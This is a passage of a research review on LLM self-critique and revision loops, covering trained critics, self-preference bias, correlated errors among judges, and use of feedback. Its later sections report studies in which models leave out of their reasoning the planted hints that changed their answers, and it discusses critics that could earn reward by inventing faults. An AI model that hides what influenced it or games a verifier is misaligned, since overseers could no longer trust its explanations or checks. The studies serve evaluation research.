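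Even so, SCoRe's largest effect was to make the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from making this mistake less often. The share of initially right answers that revision made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected rose from roughly 10% to 14.5%. If these rates held over many rounds, the trained model's accuracy would approach 86% and the untrained model's would fall to 24%. But Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, and the problems left after each round would probably be harder to correct.

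For programs, the signal was whether the code passed a set of tests, which is less reliable than an exact checker.

### Critiques written with the answer in hand

Fine-tuning can do better when the examples include critiques from stronger models. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Both had been trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. When asked to criticise its own solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model never wrote an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 8.5% of the time.

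To produce training examples, Xu and colleagues had a stronger model solve maths problems and used a program to compare its answers with the known ones. A stronger model was then told whether each answer was right and wrote a critique. If the answer was wrong, the model also wrote a revision, which they kept only if it reached the known answer. With some ordinary solutions added, the training set had just 1,730 examples. The critic's verdicts were always right in these examples because they were based on the known answers, but the method did not check whether the critiques identified the real mistakes.

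After training, each model ran its own loop, stopping when its critique judged the answer correct or when it reached its limit, which was three rounds for the smaller model and one for the larger. The smaller model's average score on five tests rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, and the larger model's rose from 64.3% to 75.4%. Xu and colleagues report that the larger model gained 18.2 points on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, but the scores they print differ by 14.2.

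Not all of this gain came from revising. Fine-tuning on the same problems without critiques raised the larger model's score to 71.6%, about two thirds of the full gain. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 77.7% before any revision and 79.8% after one round, and further rounds did not help. The smaller model benefited more from revision, rising from 57.3% without it to about 66.5%, but used nearly twice as many tokens. Its biggest gain, from 20.7% to 44.4%, was on four-option multiple-choice science questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the untrained model must often have failed to produce a usable answer, and some of the gain may come only from giving usable answers more often.

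### Revising before the draft is finished

If a loop critiques only finished drafts, an early mistake can affect everything after it. In the Blocksworld example, one badly placed block made a later move illegal. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise their reasoning while writing it. The model marks a passage as a revision, then continues from the corrected version.

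The signal came from another model, which compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues also generated several answers without revision and used their average score as a baseline. An answer with revisions earned an extra point if it clearly beat the baseline, lost a point if it was clearly worse, and lost half a point if there was little difference. The half-point penalty discouraged revisions that made little difference. When the researchers instead rewarded every revision, the average score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, was 56.2%, compared with 61.7% under the original scheme. They report that rewarding every revision led to unnecessary ones.

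The table gives average scores on ten tests:

| Model | No revision | Self-Refine prompt | Prompt to revise while writing | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 57.5 | 40.2 | 57.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9 | 65.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 69.1 |

Asking an untrained model to revise as it writes made its results much worse. Han and colleagues also state that self-refinement without known answers made every model worse, but their table shows that it raised both averages. For Qwen3-8B, the Self-Refine prompt alone produced half the gain of reinforcement learning.

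Another result is hard to reconcile with these averages. In a sample of 384 questions, the untrained model got 267 wrong, and Han and colleagues report that revision corrected 235 of them. If few right answers changed, accuracy would have risen from 30% to over 90%. Either the sample was very unusual or the 235 include answers that revision changed but did not correct.

They also retrained SCoRe on their own general-purpose data, which raised Qwen3-8B's average to 64.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's to 48.2%. So a method that teaches one model to correct maths may not suit another model or a broader set of tasks.

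### A critic for mathematical proofs

Known answers are of little use for judging proofs, because a proof may reach the right conclusion by invalid steps and many problems have no numerical answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a critic, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with small errors or gaps) or 0 (seriously flawed). The verifier learned to describe the faults in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ is the verifier's prediction.

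A verifier can earn this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults existed and justified the score. Multiplying the reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, and the training was designed to increase its ratings.

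The verifier then provided the signal for a generator. Before this training, a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In training, the proof counted for 76% of the generator's reward and its self-assessment for 24%. The table gives the reward if the format is correct and the meta-verifier fully accepts the analysis:

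| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing the proof first. After training, one model could write, criticise and revise proofs.

As the generator improved, the verifier needed labels for harder proofs. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The labels agreed well with experts in checks, but a proof with a flaw that every analysis missed would have entered the training data labelled as perfect. Training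 on a model's own judgements can therefore reinforce its blind spots.

On the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then selected the best 64, wrote eight revisions of each, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts assessed the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, against a top human score of 90.

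Passing 64 checks is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but the evidence is weaker when the proof comes from a long search. Suppose a proof has a flaw that each check has an independent 10% chance of catching. The proof passes all 64 with probability $0.9^{64} \approx 0.0012$. But a full search can produce more than 8,000 proofs. If they all had flaws like this, about ten would pass, and if the model could not detect the flaws at all, every proof would pass.

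### Training two roles on tax forms

A program that can calculate the right answers can also provide the training signal for both the generator and the verifier. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) used American tax forms, with a tax program supplying the correct entries. The generator proposed an entry for each line, and the verifier either stayed silent or objected with a claim, an argument and evidence. The generator could then revise the entry and decide whether to use the revision.

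The verifier earned a point for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a right one. The generator earned a point if the entry it chose after an objection was right. Unlike in DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier's reward did not depend on the quality of its argument, so objecting to a wrong entry earned the point even if the reason was invented.

Accuracy rose from 41% to 53% with a model of 4 billion parameters and from 53% to 57% with one of 8 billion. The best methods that trained only the generator reached 52% and 55%, so the verifier's contribution was very small. For the larger model, the entries in the test divided as follows:

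| First entry | Verifier | What happened next | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Silent | The entry stood | 43% |
| Right | Objected | The generator kept its entry | 13% |
| Wrong | Silent | The entry stood | 30% |
| Wrong | Objected | The revision was also wrong, and the generator kept its entry | 11% |
| Everything else | | | 3% |

The entries in the first two rows, which were right from the start, account for 56 of the 57 points of final accuracy, so successful repairs can have added at most about one point. The verifier missed roughly 70% of the wrong entries and objected to nearly a quarter of the right ones. The generator became better at ignoring bad objections and rejecting bad revisions, but it hardly ever turned a wrong entry into a right one. Yu and colleagues present the rise in accuracy as a benefit of training both roles. That may be correct if practising against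 a verifier improved the generator's first entries, but the rise is not evidence that the finished loop corrects many mistakes.

### Reasoning from a specification before answering

The methods above train a model to examine something it has already written. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) instead teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI used this method to train its o-series reasoning models and reported that they followed the policies very precisely.

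*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) sets out how to pass this ability from a stronger model to a weaker one:

1. The stronger model receives a user's prompt together with the relevant policies, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The weaker model receives only the prompt, and learns by fine-tuning to produce the same reasoning and answer.

The training signal here comes from another model, and larger teacher models gave safer answers. The study also traces unsafe behaviour to the model as it was before this training, which would mean that learning to reason about a policy does not fully replace earlier behaviour.

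This method differs from a critique-and-revise loop in two main ways. First, the policy shapes the answer before the model writes it, so there is no later revision that could spoil a good draft or fix a bad one. Second, the model has to remember the policy, because the text is no longer in its context. If the developer changes a rule, the model may keep following the old one until it is retrained, whereas in a loop a user can replace the document.

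A model can also reason from a specification that stays in the context. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests a method that introduces the rules in three steps. The model first works on a helpful answer using the rules about behaviour. Near the end of its reasoning, it applies the safety rules, and just before answering it checks everything against the full specification. The method takes one pass and few extra tokens, and it reduced safety violations. Generating several answers and picking the one that a scoring model rated highest did much less for safety, probably because the scoring model gave more weight to content. The final check resembles one round of self-critique, but the model checks its reasoning rather than a finished draft.

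### Written specifications in current use

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Like the principles in Constitutional AI, it is written in prose, so no program can decide whether an answer conforms to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it is formal only in the sense of being official.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version is therefore organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. This probably makes conformity harder to assess. A critic can often tell whether an answer breaks a specific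 rule, but reasonable critics may disagree about what faithfulness to someone's intent requires.

OpenAI says its current models do not fully reflect the new version of the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The company is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles. Deliberative alignment is one way to train a model on a written policy, and OpenAI used it for the o-series, but that does not establish that it will train models on the new values the same way.

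The news report compares the update to Anthropic's approach, in which a written constitution guides the model's behaviour. The name "constitution" goes back to the 2022 experiments, but they are a poor guide to how Anthropic trains its models now. Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles informally for research, and recommended that a wider group rewrite them for real use.

### Proofs that a program can check

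Mathematicians who write a proof in a formal language such as Lean do not need to rely on a model's judgement of it, because a program checks that every step follows. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for such proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though Shao and colleagues note that it needed intensive computation.

With a sound checker, a system can try any number of bad steps without making a false acceptance more likely. In DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, each additional proof is another chance for the critic to miss a flaw. A sound checker also makes it easier to divide the work among several models, since one model can use a result that another has proved without trusting that other model.

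People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Readers can compare that line with its formal version without following the proof. Neither the Model Spec nor an ethics textbook has such a short statement. Someone would first have to translate the whole document into formal language, deciding what the theory says wherever the meaning of a word is disputed.

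A model can also combine prose and formal proof by planning an argument in ordinary language before it writes the version for the checker. Shao and colleagues expect progress in prose proofs to help formal ones for this reason. At the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in prose, each solved five of the six problems.

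## Bias towards the model's own judgements and wording

A language model acting as critic may be influenced by who wrote the text, unlike a program that checks proofs. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. In a critique-and-revise loop, it could lead the model to accept drafts it should reject and leave the model's own leanings in the final text.

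### Rising scores for translations that do not improve

The first measurements of this problem inside a loop come from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*. They ran six models of the time through up to ten rounds of self-refinement. In each round the model scored its new version and kept it only if the score had gone up. They defined self-bias as the average gap between the score $\hat\theta_i$ that the model gives its own text and the true score $\theta_i$:

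$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right).$$

A few large overestimates can cancel many small underestimates, so the paper also uses a second statistic, distance skewness. It is 0 when the gaps are spread evenly around zero and approaches 1 when they lie on one side.

One task was to translate Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. A perfect translation scores 0, and a translation loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, to a minimum of −25. An automatic comparison with reference translations usually approximated the true score, but a graduate student also marked a sample of the translations from Yoruba. Based on the student's marks, ten rounds of refinement raised GPT-4's bias from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 but did not measurably improve the translations.

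One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 got this backwards three times:

| Version | Wording | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

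In a second task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words. Only about 2% of GPT-3.5's first drafts used all of them, and its bias rose sharply around the fifth round, by which point 20% of its drafts did. A draft that lacks only one word can look complete, so it is harder to fault than one that lacks many. Bias also grew over the rounds on 100 competition maths problems. The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, by an automatic measure.

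Some of this growth would happen even if the critic did not prefer its own text. Suppose every version is equally good, and the critic's score for each is 3 points too high or 3 points too low with equal probability. The average error on first drafts is zero. But the loop keeps the highest-scoring version, and after ten revisions that version's score is almost certainly 3 points too high. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model chose the best of several drafts. For Llama 2 7B, the bias was 8.8 with one draft and 20.9 with 32.

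Another of their experiments is better evidence of a preference for style. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase an unrelated system's translations without trying to improve them. The quality fell, but the models treated the paraphrases as improvements, so the bias of all three increased.

### Telling self-preference from poor judgement

A model might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries rose or fell roughly in proportion. They noted that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. However, when they swapped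 the labels naming each summary's source, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the summary labelled as their own on one of two news collections.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer just because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. When they reran four earlier experiments, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, as on one set of open-ended requests, where Gemma 2 9B's measured self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9 points.

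A critic can wrongly accept a draft because of self-preference or because it doesn't understand the theory. The user of the loop suffers equally in both cases, but hiding who wrote the draft can only help with self-preference.

Current models still favour their own answers in open-ended judgements. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Removing the marking criteria made little difference to the bias, and showing the models' names reduced it slightly.

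This result could arise without any recognition of style if a model applies the same opinions when it writes and when it judges. A model that ranks one drug as the best first choice will recommend it when writing answers and reward that recommendation when judging them. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by doctors, so their results do not show whether a model or the rest of the panel judged that model's answers more accurately.

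A model's bias towards its own answers can also depend on whether it scores or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. The critic's rankings matter when a loop chooses between drafts, and its strictness matters when the loop checks whether a single draft is good enough.

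Labels that name a text's source can bias a judge even when the text itself does not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when judges did not know the source, but they scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as someone else's lower, whatever the true source. When a self-critique loop runs in one conversation, the history effectively labels every draft as the model's own.

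### Accepting corrections that a program has certified

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. They used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word.

1. A model writes a draft, and the program finds that it breaks an instruction.
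2. The program certifies a small edit that fixes the fault without breaking any other instruction.
3. The author accepts or rejects the edit within the conversation in which it wrote the draft.
4. A model from a different family sees the same task, draft and edit in a new conversation, and makes the same decision.

Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit. Over 85 drafts, the models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is not distinguishable from zero.

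| Author of the draft | Drafts | Rejected by the author | Rejected by a fresh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The author models behaved much alike, but the fresh models varied widely. Each fresh model came from a different family than the author model, so the comparison mixes the effect of authorship with the fresh model's strictness. A strict fresh model could hide some self-preference. The experiment also used only mid-tier models and simple instructions, and Guey and Bougault say it cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

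This result is compatible with strong self-preference in rankings of medical answers. Taste and prior opinion can easily affect a judgement about which of two good answers is better, but they have almost no room to affect a check for a required word. Self-preference may therefore bias open-ended judgements but be too small to detect when the rule is easy to check.

But a checkable rule may not be enough to prevent self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria, including some from IFEval. According to Ansari and colleagues, the bias persisted even when the criteria were objective. One possible reason this differs from the revision experiment is that a judge has to notice the fault, whereas the authors in that experiment had a correction in front of them.

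*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. It shows a model the same error either in its own output or as someone else's, and measures how much less often the model corrects its own. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites the finding that appending the word "Wait" to the output reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not start checking for it.

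### When a text stops changing

Repeated revision can settle quickly. In Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. The prompt asked for clearer and more concise writing, with all claims and numbers preserved. Let $\Delta_t$ be the share of the text, measured in character edits, that changes between versions $t$ and $t+1$. At the model's default temperature (a setting that controls how random its output is), the average followed an exponential curve:

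$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070.$$

By this formula, the first revision changes about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%, after which the changes level off near 0.7%. At temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next token, all 50 abstracts reached an exact fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% reached one, after 4.66 rounds on average.

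At temperature 0, the model changed 8% of the abstracts in the last round after returning them unchanged in an earlier round. A stopping rule that requires two identical versions in a row can therefore end the loop when later rounds would still have changed the text.

A fixed point shows only that this model, with this prompt, makes no further changes. If the coffee forecast wrongly gives the new price as 33, a model told to preserve numbers will polish the sentence and then, on later passes, return it unchanged with the price still wrong. Adding the theory to the prompt helps only if the model reads the theory correctly.

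Wu and colleagues checked quality in ten of the texts using Gemini 3.5 Flash, which preferred the final version every time and found no loss of technical meaning. They describe the end state as one that the model prefers, but the abstracts began as finished work and changed little. A stronger test would be to start from several very different drafts of the same abstract and check whether they end up alike.

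### Justifying a biased step

A bias that enters early can shape the reasoning that follows. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models continue a line of reasoning that began with a stereotype, for example that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate suits the job better. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the continuation contained a word such as "Wait" or "But", which often signals a change of mind. Even in these cases, the models usually justified the stereotype and reached the biased conclusion.

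This differs from the blind-spot experiments, where "Wait" succeeded. A second look can expose a slip in arithmetic because the slip conflicts with the rest of the calculation, whereas a stereotype can be the premise of an otherwise consistent argument. In the plan for settling a strike, the first step might assume that the workers are less willing to compromise than the employer. If every later step follows from that assumption and from a textbook on negotiation, a critic that checks only whether each step follows from the last will approve the whole plan, so the critic needs to check the premises separately.

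The forced opening makes the problem more common, but the problem also occurs without it. Qwen3-8B made 89 errors on 1,000 ordinary questions about social groups, and in 29.2% of those errors its reasoning relied on stereotypes.

Prompting four models without special training to correct their own answers lowered their average scores on eight tests of fairness and general reasoning by 6.5 to 13.5 points. After Feng and colleagues trained a model to repair biased reasoning, self-correction raised its average score by 0.3 to 0.5 points. As with the maths training described earlier, much of the benefit was that revision no longer made good answers worse.

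### Training repeatedly on a model's own output

Developers also use revised answers as training data, as in Constitutional AI. If each new model learns from the previous one's output, a small leaning might grow with every generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by fine-tuning a series of models, each on text from its predecessor. They used seven planted traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity.

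Most traits stayed about as strong or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, a trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes could reverse the result. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

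The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original. Copying a model's output is therefore much less likely to strengthen a leaning than repeatedly rewarding that output, though the leaning may remain. The experiments involved conspicuous traits and no critique step, so they do not show what happens to a subtle misreading of a theory.

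### Reviewing in a fresh session

Seth Herd suggested having a fresh instance of the model review each plan. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a similar idea on 30 pieces of code, technical writing and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece under four conditions. The F1 score in the last column combines the two columns before it.

| Review | Objections that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
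|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was reliably better than a second review in the same session, but its lead of 1.5 points over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. Reviews in all four conditions missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

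Even this modest result has several limitations. The model reviewed the Korean texts in English in the fresh sessions but in Korean in the original one. Song also excluded one run of the same-session review because its records might not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the fresh review would have been significantly better than all three alternatives. Starting a new session takes little effort, but this experiment gives no good reason to expect a large gain from it. In a loop that checks conformity, the new session would also need to be given the theory.

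### Using a different model as critic

A critic from another company shares less of the generator's style, but it may share its mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

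Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these shared errors, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. But shared errors also affected judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for marking others, this method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model used as the standard.

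Changing the critic raises the ceiling on valid approvals only if the new critic accepts fewer of the generator's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

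$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%, and with 0.26 it is 8.2%. But if the more independent critic is also less accurate and accepts 27% of false claims, the figure is 10.0%, slightly worse than the 9.8% with the more correlated critic.

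The two correlations come from their experiments with 15 open models. They measured errors with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models were judging fixed claims, so these figures do not measure how a critic treats text that another model just wrote. Still, they suggest that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a critic.

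Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. With a correction for a general tendency to say yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It can't catch a mistake that leaves the two verdicts consistent with each other. If two critics both misread the loss of 15 sacks as 15 per cent, they will both reject the claim that the coffee price ends above 34 and accept the claim that it doesn't.

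### Feedback from outside

Accurate external feedback had a much larger effect in the translation experiments. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, identified by a program with access to the reference translation. The human score for the sentence about diabetic mice improved from −11 to −2 and then to −1. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback on artificially damaged answers raised the share of problems fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. On more natural examples, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, respectively.

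A model may not make full use of good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten more attempts at problems they had got wrong. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback. It had the correct answer and, where available, a full solution, but could not reveal the answer. All the models tested levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. On a maths competition, the best were still 15 to 25 points short.

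For Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors on four tests. A language model classified these errors and agreed with human checkers on 96% of a sample. The category includes cases where the model understood the feedback but lacked the skill to act on it.

Some of the failures involved repeating rejected answers. On science questions with four options, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 86% after ten rounds of being told only that its answer was wrong. A program that never repeated a rejected option would have reached 100% by the fourth attempt. Detailed feedback raised Maverick's score to 96.5%.

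Jiang and colleagues tried drawing 25 new answers each time and discarding any that the model had already given. This improved the model's scores, but they stayed below target on every test. They found no clear link between the model's resistance to feedback and its confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps.

The models did worst on multiplication under altered rules, which required them to treat ordinary decimal numbers as base 16. None got more than 20% right after ten rounds. The feedback was also less reliable on this task, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores. Models may have the same difficulty with a theory that contradicts familiar rules, even when the critic applies it correctly.

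## Influences on a plan that its explanation does not show

A critic reads a plan and its explanation but doesn't observe the computation that produced them. So even a critic that judges every claim correctly will miss an influence that left no faulty claim in the text.

### A leaning that the theory permits

In the clinic example, the manuals require at least one of the two nurses, Anna and Ben, to be on duty at night and at least one to be off, so either can take the shift. Suppose the model has picked up the idea from its training text that women spend the night at home with their families, and so it gives the shift to Ben nine times out of ten. For those nights, it explains that Ben's presence satisfies the safety manual and Anna's absence satisfies the manual on working hours, both of which are true. The critic checks the rota against each manual every night and approves it.

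Refinement doesn't weaken this leaning. Suppose that 72% of first drafts put Ben on duty, 8% put Anna on duty and 20% break a rule. An exact checker rejects the last group, and the loop redraws those rotas until the checker approves. The share of final rotas with Ben on duty is then

$$\frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.08} = 0.90,$$

which is also his share of the valid first drafts. Conformity has risen from 80% to 100%, and the leaning is exactly as strong as before. If the critic is the same model and shares the leaning, the loop can even strengthen it, much as self-preference does. With a critic that approves 95% of Ben's rotas but only 60% of Anna's, Ben's share rises to 93%.

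The imbalance becomes visible only when someone compares many rotas. Only after someone has noticed it could the clinic extend the theory with a rule against it. If the manual on working hours limited each nurse to 16 nights a month, a critic that checked a whole month at once could flag the problem.

A rota that breaks the manual but comes with a plausible explanation is a different kind of failure. Suppose the model sends both nurses home and explains that a doctor who can be reached by phone counts as a nurse on duty. The manual doesn't allow that, so approving the rota would be a false acceptance, which a more careful critic would avoid. More care wouldn't help with Ben's shifts, because there is no mistake for the critic to find.

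### Planted hints

Researchers study hidden influences by planting one and checking whether the model mentions it. The method goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to the prompts for hard reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, for example, and others had a pattern in the positions of the right answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but that the explanations didn't mention them.

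In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

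Young ran a larger version on 12 open models, the newest of them from early 2026:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another model reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

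The answers switched in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model, when averaged over the kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this rate. The table breaks the results down by hint. Its last column uses a looser method, which counted any reasoning with certain keywords as acknowledging the hint and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

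| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

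The first row is closest to a critique-and-revise loop, where the editing model usually has its own earlier drafts in context. Models were least likely to acknowledge that they had been influenced by an earlier answer presented as their own.

The second row shows how much the result depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Reasoning can mention the expert and then present the conclusion as the model's own work. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, while the stricter judge checks whether the conclusion depended on the hint. Such differences, and more explicit hints, may explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the Anthropic study. These figures therefore can't establish a trend between 2025 and 2026.

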